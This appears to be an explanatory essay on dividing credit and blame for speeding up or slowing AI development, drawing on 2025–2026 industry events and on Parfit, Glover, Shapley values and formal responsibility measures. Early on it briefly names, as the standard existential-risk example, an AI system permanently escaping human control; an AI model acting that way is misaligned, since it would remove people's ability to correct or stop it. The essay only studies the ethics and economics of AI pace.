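# Credit and blame for speeding up or slowing down AI development

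## What it means to credit or blame someone for the pace of AI

Companies, researchers, investors and governments all affect how soon more powerful AI systems arrive. Some people who study and build AI think that a faster arrival makes a catastrophe more likely, and that the catastrophe would harm everybody, including people who had no part in building the systems. If they are right, speeding up the work does some harm and slowing it down does some good, so it is worth asking how much of that harm or good each party is responsible for. The answer depends partly on moral philosophy and economics, and largely on guesses about what competitors would have done otherwise.

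A small case from late 2025 illustrates most of the difficulties in assigning credit or blame for the pace of AI. In November, Google released Gemini 3, a model that beat its competitors on several benchmarks. On December 1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent his staff a memo declaring a "code red". He wanted to put more resources into ChatGPT and delay other projects, including the company's advertising plans (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). On December 11, OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, less than a month after its previous one.

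It is hard to say how much of this was Google's doing. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of applications, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but did not explain its date, since the model had been "in the works for a while". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, also reported that outside customers had been testing the model for several weeks, which would mean that OpenAI had finished it before Altman wrote his memo. But according to BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week*, the technology site The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned the release for later in December and brought it forward under pressure from competitors.

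Both accounts could be true, because a company can finish a model well before releasing it, and a rival's success can lead it to release the model sooner. In that case, Google brought the release forward by three weeks at most and may not have affected how capable OpenAI's models were, which is what matters for the danger. The effect would be larger if the extra staff and computing power also helped OpenAI build its next model sooner.

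The same dispute arises about whole companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company was founded on the idea that building AI carefully, and getting others to copy its safety practices, could make the overall risk lower than if the company did not exist. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Shaya Zarkesh, an early employee who quit in 2026, is much less sure that this has worked. Zarkesh's *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) says that Anthropic has "significantly accelerated the AI race", partly by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself. The letter also gives the company a great deal of credit for admitting outside evaluators and for delaying its next large training run. The two agree that Anthropic has sped the field up and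 has also pushed other companies in good directions. They disagree about the net effect, which depends on what would have happened without Anthropic, and nobody can observe that.

### Why speed might matter, and the terms of the argument

The danger at issue is existential risk (x-risk), the probability of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The usual example is an AI system that permanently escapes human control. Acceleration is how much sooner an action makes powerful AI arrive, measured in days, weeks or months. For example, a researcher who publishes a training method that lets every lab finish its next model two weeks early has accelerated AI by two weeks.

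There are two main reasons to think that acceleration raises existential risk. The simpler one is that safety work takes time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that AI had begun to advance drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors, and that developers had to slow down so that risk prevention could keep up.

The other reason is pressure on rivals, which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. If one company spends less on safety in order to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut their own safety spending. Once they have all done so, they hold roughly the same places as before, but their systems are riskier. The term "race dynamics" refers to competitors speeding up, or cutting safety work, because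 others do. OpenAI's hurried December release would be a mild example, if The Verge's report was accurate. The argument depends on a real advantage in being first. Companies have less reason to race where that advantage is weak, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that in many markets latecomers do better.

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who acts. Faulty brakes, for instance, endanger pedestrians as well as the car's buyer. With existential risk, nearly the whole cost is external. A company that caused a catastrophe would lose everything, but its loss would be a tiny part of the total. A company that weighed only its own losses would therefore develop AI faster than is good for everyone else.

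The counterfactual impact of an action is the value of the world with the action minus its value without it. Measuring Gemini 3's counterfactual impact on the release date of GPT-5.2 would require knowing when OpenAI would have released the model without Gemini 3. People in the industry do make such estimates. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line".

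An outcome is overdetermined when it would have occurred even without any one of its contributors. Anthropic released another strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, shortly after Google released Gemini 3, so Altman might well have declared his code red even if one of the two companies had released nothing that month.

Credit and blame also depend on whether the judgement is ex ante, based on what people could expect beforehand, or ex post, based on what happened. On December 1 Altman had reason to fear that Gemini 3 would hurt ChatGPT badly, but it later did less damage than he had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. The memo may therefore have been sensible ex ante and unnecessary ex post. Ex post judgement is close to useless for x-risk, because there may be nobody left to assign blame after a catastrophe, and if none happens, the outcome doesn't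 distinguish a reckless developer from a careful one.

### From an action to a share of the blame

Anyone who wants to put a size on the credit or blame for an action has to complete four steps:

1. The action changes the pace of AI by some number of weeks.
2. The change of pace alters the risk.
3. The altered risk has a value, in lives or money or whatever else one counts.
4. Those who contributed divide that value among them.

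Suppose, using invented numbers, that a release brings powerful AI forward by two weeks, and that each week of acceleration adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of human extinction. The release then adds a 2 in 100,000 chance. Counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, the expected loss is 160,000 lives, and a lab that carries a quarter of the responsibility answers for 40,000 of them. Because the calculation multiplies these numbers together, a tenfold error in any of them produces a tenfold error in the result, and if any of them is zero, the result is zero.

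It is hard to estimate by how many weeks someone sped up or slowed down AI development, since even a single lab's speed is hard to measure with its full cooperation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff working at Anthropic for about eleven weeks in 2026 and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate. METR's main benchmark gave a figure of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated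 reason was that the information could accelerate other developers.

Even a perfect version of that measurement would not complete the first step, because it compares Anthropic with its own past. Blame requires a comparison with what would have happened had Anthropic acted differently, and an estimate of how much Anthropic affected other developers' pace. Measurements of the whole field can provide evidence that progress sped up, but they don't show how much any one developer contributed. For example, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics and attributes it to reasoning models.

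How much a week's delay changes the risk is even more uncertain, and has probably changed over time. Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangerous ones. By 2026 he thought that an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a research group, replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. Because both estimates are in years, it is hard to tell how much a single week matters.

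Anthropic, for example, decided to postpone the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison suggests how much ground Anthropic gave up, but not how much the delay improved safety. A company can put itself at a large disadvantage and improve safety very little.

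It is also debatable whether slowing AI development would reduce risk. Amodei opposes a complete halt partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. If he is right, some kinds of slowdown would increase the risk.

Even if we knew the change in risk, how much it matters would depend on which people we count. The example's figure of 160,000 lives includes only people now alive. Adding all the people who might otherwise have lived in later centuries makes it many orders of magnitude larger. Earlier AI could also bring earlier cures, which would count against the loss. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

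Responsibility then has to be divided among the contributors, which is hard when the outcome was overdetermined. If either Google's release or Anthropic's would have been enough to set off the code red, then taking away one of them changes nothing. Neither company seems to have made a difference, although the two together did. If every contributor was necessary, however, each made the whole difference, and their shares add up to far more than the harm. Altman could also have read the benchmark scores and gone on as before. Measuring the effect in weeks won't settle how much of a rival's reaction belongs to the company that provoked it and how much to the rival.

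### Deciding, judging and setting incentives

People who argue about blame for the pace of AI often have different purposes, and an answer that suits one purpose can be bad for another.

A researcher deciding whether to accept a job at an AI lab needs to estimate beforehand what will change if she does. If someone equally good would take the job the following week, her effect on the pace of AI may be close to nothing, however harmful the lab is. Her effect is easy to confuse with the lab's. Zarkesh left Anthropic partly because of lost confidence that the world was better off for the company's existence. That is a judgment about the whole company, and the effect of one resignation is surely much smaller.

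Judging what someone has already done also involves what they knew at the time and whether they kept their word. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly." One can agree or disagree with him without estimating by how many weeks either company sped up AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports METR's finding and notes that Amodei had publicly urged the industry to slow down while METR was still at work. A reader may hold that against Anthropic without knowing whether anyone else would have slowed down if Anthropic had.

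When the aim is to create incentives, what matters is how people will behave once they know the rule. A strictly fair division of blame may work badly for this purpose. If either of two labs would have caused the same acceleration without the other, a rule that penalizes each only for the difference it made penalizes neither, and both carry on. It might be better to penalize each lab for the full harm, even though the penalties then add up to twice the damage. Incentives must also depend on facts that outsiders can verify, which rules out private intentions and unpublished release plans.

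Askell and colleagues think that established industries such as pharmaceuticals mostly avoid a race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market forces make companies bear more of the cost of their failures. But liability applies only after harm has occurred, and a large enough disaster could leave no working court and no company able to pay. For AI that advances in sudden leaps, Askell and colleagues expect more from measures taken beforehand, such as industry self-regulation or international oversight.

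There are three competing views on how to divide responsibility. The first is that a developer is responsible only for the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The second is that everyone who contributed is responsible for a share of the whole effect, even if their absence would have changed nothing. The third is that responsibility depends on conduct, so people are to blame for acting recklessly or breaking a promise regardless of how much difference it made.

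## The view that only the difference made counts

On the first view, people are responsible only for their counterfactual impact, which is how much better or worse the world is with their action than without it. A lab whose release brings powerful AI forward by two weeks is responsible for two weeks' worth of added risk, even if the field as a whole has moved forward by years.

The best reason to measure responsibility this way is that other measures lead people to choose badly. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a hundred miners trapped in a flooding shaft. Four people can save them by standing on a platform that raises the lift. Five people are free to help, but one of them could instead save ten other people elsewhere by himself. If the rescuers divide the credit equally, he gets credit for twenty lives by joining and only ten by leaving. But the other four will save the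 miners anyway, so if he joins, ten people die needlessly. Counting only the difference he makes gives him credit for no lives if he joins and ten if he leaves, which correctly favors leaving.

In a second version, only four people can help, the platform needs all of them, and one of them could save fifty others elsewhere. If credit is divided equally, he gets credit for 25 lives if he stays and 50 if he leaves, so he should leave, and a hundred miners die. If only the difference made counts, he gets credit for a hundred lives if he stays. The same is true of each of the four, so their impacts add up to four hundred lives when only a hundred were at stake. Parfit accepts this, because each of them does save a hundred people with the help of the others. The view therefore doesn't always reduce responsibility, since someone whom nobody could replace is responsible for the whole result.

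This view is also arguably fair. Suppose a lab publishes a training method a week before a rival was going to publish the same one. Blaming the lab for everything the method later makes possible would mean blaming it for things that were only a week away anyway.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do a thing if a given person did not. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it as an excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons, agreeing that the country would do better without such research but saying, correctly, that another scientist would take the job. Glover points out that a hired killer could say the same. Still, he finds the excuse hard to refute for anyone who judges actions by their consequences, and he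 doesn't think that asking "what if everyone did that?" refutes it.

Glover answers that people who use the excuse usually overlook part of the difference they make. The scientist could look for more useful work, which the rival candidate might not have done. Refusing on principle may influence colleagues, which merely failing to get the job would not. People who spend years on work they disapprove of can also become less honest elsewhere. Glover admits that these side effects won't always be enough to justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job.

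Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had side effects of this kind. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff members still at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before, writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that he had planned to explain his decision at some point, but Coxon's resignation made him want to say more right away. Replacing Coxon would not undo these effects, though it is hard to say whether they slowed AI down by even a day.

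People sometimes justify an action by claiming that someone worse will do it if they don't. *The Moral Problem of Worse Actors* discusses cases in which an ordinarily decent person ought not to do something, except that a less decent person will do it otherwise. Anthropic's founding argument, that a careful developer at the frontier could lower the overall risk, is partly of this kind. The paper warns that bad actors may use the same reasoning to justify objectionable conduct. AI labs can easily accept the argument, since most presumably think they are more responsible than their competitors.

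Even when someone else would probably have done the same work soon, that may not reduce a lab's impact by much. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival would publish a lab's new method four weeks later, and a 10% chance that nobody else would find it for a year. By publishing, the lab brings the method forward by an expected 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 52 = 8.8 weeks. More than half of that comes from the 10% chance of a year's delay.

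### Whether safety researchers should keep quiet

Safety researchers have applied this reasoning to themselves. Almost anything that helps people understand AI systems may also help them build more powerful ones, so publishing safety research could speed up work on AI capabilities.

A calculation from online debates suggests that the danger of safety research speeding up capabilities is small. It assumes that more than ten people work on capabilities for every one who works on safety, and that the two groups are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to working full time on capabilities, capabilities would then advance less than 10% faster. Their accidental contribution should be much smaller. But if safety researchers stopped publishing and could no longer build on each other's results, safety work might slow down by half.

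A little algebra shows what the conclusion depends on. Say that powerful AI is T weeks away if no safety research leaks into capabilities. Publishing speeds up capabilities work by a fraction x, and secrecy slows down safety work by a fraction s. With publication, safety researchers have T/(1 + x) weeks at full pace. With secrecy they have T weeks at a pace of 1 − s. Publication therefore produces more safety work before powerful AI arrives whenever

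x < s / (1 − s).

If secrecy halves the pace, the right-hand side is 1, so accidental contributions would have to double the speed of capabilities work before secrecy was worthwhile. If secrecy reduces the pace by only 5%, a speed-up of a little over 5% is enough. The one-half figure is an assumption, and most of the argument's strength comes from it. The algebra also ignores other uses of a delay. Governments, for example, could use it to prepare even if safety researchers got less done.

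The assumption of equal talent matters less than one might expect. If safety researchers were three times as productive as capabilities researchers, the limit would rise from 10% to 30%, still far from doubling the speed.

Breakthroughs are a bigger problem, because one idea can matter more than thousands of ordinary papers, and an average hides its effect. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Some researchers developed the method for safety reasons, but critics say it turned strange text predictors into a useful product. Defenders reply that simpler methods work nearly as well and that companies would have adopted it anyway. Even if they would have, adopting it earlier would still have made some difference.

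The calculation also assumes that returns are linear, so that 10% more researchers produce 10% more progress. In one respect this is usually an overestimate, because some researchers would duplicate each other's work. But a published idea differs from an extra researcher, since every lab can use it at once. Counting people also leaves out the AI systems that now help build their successors.

Some advocates of secrecy think that if a publication helps capabilities more than safety, that is a reason to withhold it, even if the effect is small. They expect that publications usually will, since many more people work on capabilities. But someone who cares about the difference made also has to count what is lost by staying silent, so the sizes of the effects matter. Opponents of secrecy add that AI labs already have more ideas than they can test and ignore most of those that arrive without experimental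 evidence. That seems a good reason not to worry about publishing a speculative essay, but a much weaker reason to publish a tested technique that cuts the cost of training.

In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, a 2023 forum post against secrecy policies, quotes someone involved who came to think MIRI had been too cautious. MIRI had feared that its way of thinking would spread through other safety researchers to OpenAI, but did not have enough evidence for this.

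One reader of the post defended deciding case by case. If everyone who builds powerful AI will have to discover a certain idea, someone else will eventually publish it, and a safety researcher can wait until then to discuss it openly. The usual excuse for publishing an idea is that it will come out soon anyway. That does make publishing less harmful, but it also means that less is lost by waiting.

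### Whether they should leave

The same post criticises what it calls individual withdrawal, in which people who worry about AI refuse to work on it. It treats this separately from government rules and agreements between companies, which can slow many developers at once. If worried researchers leave, the post argues, companies will carry on with staff who worry less. Safety research will have fewer jobs, and those who do it will have less access to the newest systems. Governments may also stop listening to warnings, because these carry more weight from people who have built powerful AI. The post describes the benefit of withdrawal as "a minor slowdown in AI progress".

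The post leaves the reader to estimate the size of that slowdown, so its conclusion is less secure than its tone suggests. It also quotes people who disagree. Nate Soares of MIRI calls advancing the frontier of AI capabilities "highly anti-social", and another writer warns that people who go into AI to help usually end up working mainly on capabilities.

In October 2026, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He admitted that he had once fallen into "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. Such reasoning is a serious problem for anyone who relies on counterfactual impact, because a researcher estimating how replaceable she is may also want to keep her job. The author's reply to a reader of the 2023 post suggests a bias in the other direction, that frightened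 people may find uncertain harms more plausible than equally uncertain benefits.

The difference a departure makes depends largely on what the person was working on and what they do next. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to the resignation note reproduced in Revkin (2026), *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. His departure left Anthropic with one fewer researcher making models more capable, at least until it replaced him. Benton worked on safety, so his departure alone would have slowed safety work rather than the development of more capable models. But he was moving to METR to evaluate AI companies from outside, so the effect of his choice is the difference between what he can achieve there and what he would have achieved at Anthropic, adjusted for the work of whoever takes his old job.

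### When nobody seems to have made a difference

The main objection to the view is that it can imply that no one is to blame for a harm. Parfit describes two men who shoot a third at the same moment, each with a shot that would have killed him on its own. Neither man made the victim worse off, since the other's shot would have killed him anyway. If only the difference made counts, neither did anything wrong, which is absurd.

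Parfit's solution, in 1984, was that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He defined the group responsible as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm if all of them had acted differently, which excludes bystanders. If the group didn't have to be the smallest, Fred Astaire would count as one of the killers, since the victim would also have lived if both gunmen and Astaire had acted differently.

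Four years later he changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that the effects of single acts are enough. He now assigned blame by the effects that someone had reason to expect, each multiplied by its probability. If neither gunman knew about the other, each expected to kill, so each is to blame. If they agreed on the plan beforehand, each made a difference at that point by making the other more likely to shoot.

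AI research also differs from the shooting in that discoveries rarely happen at exactly the same time. Suppose three labs independently find the same method in weeks 10, 12 and 14, and without them nobody would have found it until week 52. Without the first lab, the method would have arrived in week 12, so the first lab made a difference of two weeks and the other two made none. Together, though, the three labs brought the method forward by 42 weeks, and this way of counting assigns 40 of those weeks to nobody.

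Judging each lab by the difference it could expect to make beforehand helps somewhat. Suppose each lab thinks each of its rivals has an independent one-in-five chance of failing or holding back. The first lab then expects to bring the method forward by 3.9 weeks by going ahead, the second by 1.9 and the third by 1.5. Every lab now makes some expected difference, but the three figures add up to only about seven weeks, well short of 42. Dividing up the whole effect requires a different rule, such as the Shapley value.

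A defender of the view can reply that the missing weeks are not a mistake, because no lab could have prevented the full 42 weeks by stopping alone. But a lab might have been able to persuade the others to stop too. Parfit says that a person who made the best choice on his own may still have failed to do what he ought, if he could have persuaded his group to do something better. Trying to arrange a joint delay has its own expected impact, so a lab with a good chance of arranging one is responsible for much more than 3.9 weeks.

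Individual researchers more often have the excuse that their part is too small to matter. Glover answers this kind of excuse with a story in which a hundred bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from each of a hundred plates. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers all go hungry again. Glover concludes that if a hundred such acts together do a noticeable harm, each does a hundredth of it.

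He distinguishes this from an election, where an extra vote changes nothing unless it makes or breaks a tie. The pace of AI is probably more like the beans, since many small improvements add up to weeks. There may be exceptions, such as an extra researcher at a lab that is only waiting for more computer chips. This may be like the case in Parfit's draft where people pour water into a cart for thirsty men in the desert, and another pint overflows once the cart is full.

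Small changes in the probability of a catastrophe count, even though the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Parfit notes that a nuclear engineer who would sensibly ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person should not ignore the same chance of killing a million. If each week of acceleration adds a 1 in 100,000 risk of extinction, the figure invented earlier, speeding AI up by one hour would kill about 480 people in expectation.

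This does not settle cases in which people have no agreement with others and are certain that those others will go ahead. If holding back requires no sacrifice, Parfit thinks that they should do it whenever there is the slightest chance that enough others will too. If it does require a sacrifice, as it usually does for a company, and there is no such chance, the expected difference gives them no reason to hold back. Parfit then turns to their motives, which may or may not deserve blame. *Overdetermination and Obligation* also appeals to the intentions of those who act, and rejects Parfit's earlier idea that an act can be wrong because of what a group does.

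## The view that everyone who contributed carries a share

On the second view, everyone who helped cause something bears a share of the responsibility, even if the others would have brought it about without them. It is hard to say how large each share should be. Equal shares are simple, but a lab that trailed its competitors seems to bear less responsibility than the one in the lead.

The usual way to set each party's share is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. The calculation treats the parties as joining one at a time. A party's marginal contribution is the amount the total changes when it joins, which depends on who has already joined. Its Shapley value is the average of its marginal contributions over every possible order of joining.

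In symbols, let n be the number of parties and v(S) the effect that a group S would have without the rest. The share of party i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of members in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is what i adds to S.

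No other rule has all four of these properties:

- The shares add up to the whole effect.
- Two parties that would add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- A party that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- When there are two separate effects, a party's share of the combination is the sum of its shares of each.

The first property rules out double counting. The third gives bystanders no share, so Fred Astaire carries none of the blame for Parfit's shooting. The fourth has less obvious moral appeal, but it isn't needed. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern 2019) relies on a 1985 proof that the first two properties are enough when combined with another: if a party contributes at least as much to every group in one situation as in a second, its share must be at least as large in the first.

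### Three labs and six points of risk

Suppose labs A, B and C all race to build powerful AI, and existential risk is 6 percentage points higher than if none of them had raced. Suppose also that any one lab racing alone would have added all 6 points. If one lab had held back, the other two would still have raced and the risk would have been the same, so each lab's counterfactual impact is zero.

In the Shapley value calculation, the first lab to join adds 6 points and the other two add nothing. Each lab comes first in two of the six possible orders, so its average contribution is (6 + 6) / 6 = 2 points.

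In a second case, the danger comes from a chase. A is the leader, and the harm needs A and at least one pursuer, B or C. If A holds back, the 6 points disappear. If only B holds back, C is still chasing and nothing changes. The counterfactual impacts are therefore 6, 0 and 0. The Shapley values come from the six orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 6 | 0 |
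| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The pursuers may or may not deserve a third of the blame between them, but giving them none seems wrong because there would be no chase without them.

The same approach divides the 42 weeks from the earlier example, in which three labs found a method in weeks 10, 12 and 14 and nobody else would have found it until week 52. Any one of the three would have brought it forward to week 14 or earlier, so they split the 38 weeks from 14 to 52 equally. The two faster labs split the two weeks from 12 to 14, and the fastest lab gets the two weeks from 10 to 12. This accounts for all 42 weeks, giving the labs about 15.7, 13.7 and 12.7.

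Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues for this kind of accounting, mostly with examples from charity, and admits to "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship". Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and either would have done so without the other, so neither had any counterfactual impact. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. Counterfactual accounting has the opposite problem when everyone is necessary, as with Parfit's four rescuers. If saving a life takes a charity, a researcher, a writer and a donor, each can claim the whole life, and their claims add up to four lives. The Shapley value gives each of them a quarter of the credit for the one life saved.

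In another of Sempere's examples, ten people each reproduce GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld, and put their copies online. The first copy does all the damage, which Sempere sets at 10 million units. Each person can say that the other nine would have done it anyway, so all ten are blameless if they are judged by the difference each one made. Under Shapley values, each is responsible for a million units.

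### How close each lab came to being decisive

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single vote is decisive, but if five voters had switched sides, each of the remaining six votes would have been. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate had won 6–5, each winning vote would have been decisive, so each of those voters would have a degree of 1.

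When any one lab is enough to cause the harm, both rivals would have to hold back before A's racing mattered, so k is 2 and A's degree is 1/3. If the harm needs any two of the three labs, only one rival would have to hold back, and the degree is 1/2. The rules compare as follows, with all three labs racing in every case:

| What the harm needs | Counterfactual impact of A, B, C | Shapley value of A, B, C | Degree of responsibility of A, B, C |
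|---|---|---|---|
| Any one lab | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Any two labs | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| All three labs | 6, 6, 6 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| A and a pursuer | 6, 0, 0 | 4, 1, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |

The degrees add up to 1 in the first row, 1.5 in the second and 3 in the third, so they are not shares, and it would be a mistake to multiply them by the harm to calculate what each lab owes. But they reflect a difference that the Shapley value does not. The labs are interchangeable in each of the first three rows, so each has a Shapley value of 2, whether it could have prevented all of the harm alone or none of it. Many people would blame a lab more in the third row than in the first.

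Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. It gives the same result for the only voter in a 1–0 election as for each of the hundred who win one 100–99. It also ignores how much each person contributed, which they propose to fix with weights. They illustrate this with a porch that collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. The example fails because they set the porch's limit at 999 pounds, which makes both loads necessary and gives both people a degree of 1 with or without weights. If either load alone would have been enough, the weights would give 0.9 and 0.1. AI labs could be weighted by computing power, but a small lab with one important idea would then receive too little blame.

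The degree of responsibility is calculated as if everyone knew the facts. Chockler and Halpern use "blame" for a second measure, the degree of responsibility that an agent could expect to have given what it knew before acting. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of them knows who has it. After they shoot, the one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But each had a one-in-ten chance of having the live bullet, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

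Labs don't know their rivals' plans. Suppose any one of three labs is enough to cause the harm, and lab A thinks each of its two rivals has an independent one-in-five chance of holding back. There is a 64% chance that both rivals race, which makes A's degree of responsibility 1/3, a 32% chance that only one does, which makes it 1/2, and a 4% chance that neither does, which makes it 1. A's degree of blame is the probability-weighted average, about 0.41. Its expected counterfactual impact is only 4% of the harm, because it makes a difference only if both rivals hold back.

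The result depends on which beliefs go into the calculation. If a drug kills a patient and the doctor had never heard of its side effects, he has no blame based on what he believed, but he may have a great deal based on what he would have believed after reading the medical literature. The definition works with either set of beliefs. But if we used a lab's actual beliefs, the lab could avoid blame by never looking into the dangers of its models, so it seems better to use what it ought to have known.

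A contributor's share of blame also depends on whether it is calculated before or after the harm. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer whose spraying raises a neighbor's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, where a cold costs the neighbor $300. Before anyone falls ill, the expected harm from spraying is $30. If the neighbor does catch a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that the spraying was responsible, so the farmer's blame is worth $100. The two figures agree on average, since the neighbor falls ill 30% of the time. After an extinction, nobody could collect the second sum, so only the first could be used.

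### Blaming the group first

Friedenberg and Halpern start with a hundred fishermen who live by a lake. If ten or more of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish whatever he does, so he overfishes too, and the fish die. Each bears almost no blame individually, because he was right about the others and made almost no difference, but the group is plainly to blame.

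Their solution is to work out the group's blame before anyone's share of it. They compare the probability of the harm with what it would have been if the group had coordinated on something better, and then discount the result for the cost of coordinating:

group blame = (reduction in probability) × (N − extra cost) / N

The number N sets how far cost counts as an excuse. The method calculates the group's blame using whichever alternative open to the group produces the most blame. It repeats this calculation for every smaller group, and the Shapley value then turns the results into a share for each member.

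In the first three-lab case, only all three labs together could have prevented the harm. If they could have agreed to hold back at an extra cost equal to a quarter of N, the group's blame is 6 × 3/4 = 4.5 points, and each lab carries 1.5. If no agreement would have held because they had no way to check on one another, the group's blame is close to zero. Whether the labs wanted an agreement doesn't affect their blame. Fishermen who decide that lobbying for a catch limit is too expensive could still have lobbied, so under the formula the expense only partly excuses them.

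Friedenberg and Halpern calculate shares of blame for a committee of seven that fails to pass a bill everyone wanted passed. Members can vote yes or no and can also spend effort pressing the others to vote yes. For a member who votes no, the group's blame is 0.390 and her share of it is 0.073. If she believes pressure is less effective, the group's blame falls to 0.317 but her share rises to 0.079, because her vote matters more when the committee has less chance of persuading people. A member with the original beliefs who votes yes still has a share of 0.022, since she could have pressed the others harder. By this reasoning, a lab that quietly holds back may carry some blame for a race it made no effort to stop.

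Later work adapts these ideas to situations involving chance. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) describe two self-driving cars approaching a junction in snow. If neither brakes, they crash. If both brake, the first has a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second has a 60% chance, so there is still a 12% chance of a crash. Mu and Najib hold neither car responsible for that 12%. When neither car brakes, Mu and Najib divide responsibility for the remaining 88 percentage points between the two cars.

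The calculation uses the probability of a crash if some cars behave as they did and the rest do all they can to prevent it. That probability is 12% if both cars try to prevent the crash, 60% if only the first refuses to brake, 20% if only the second refuses, and 100% if both refuse. The first car adds 48 points if it is counted first and 80 if it is counted second, for an average of 64. The second car's average is 24. The first car carries more of the responsibility because its better brakes gave it more power to avoid the crash.

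Applied to AI, this would put more responsibility on labs that could have reduced the danger. No lab would be responsible for the risk that would have remained even if all of them had done their best. If other developers would have added 1 of the 6 points anyway, the three labs would share responsibility for only 5.

Each contributor's share also depends on how the others would have reacted. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, imagine four bystanders who arrive one after another at an accident with three victims. Each can save one victim, but only the first helps. If the other three would have stood by no matter what anyone else did, each of them carries a third of the responsibility. But if the fourth would have helped had the third done so, the third carries two-thirds, and the second and fourth carry a sixth each. These are the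 same proportions as in the chase between A, B and C, and the reason is the same. The third bystander could have saved everyone by changing only her own behavior, while the second and fourth would both have had to change theirs. Like the third bystander, a lab carries a larger share if others would have copied its restraint.

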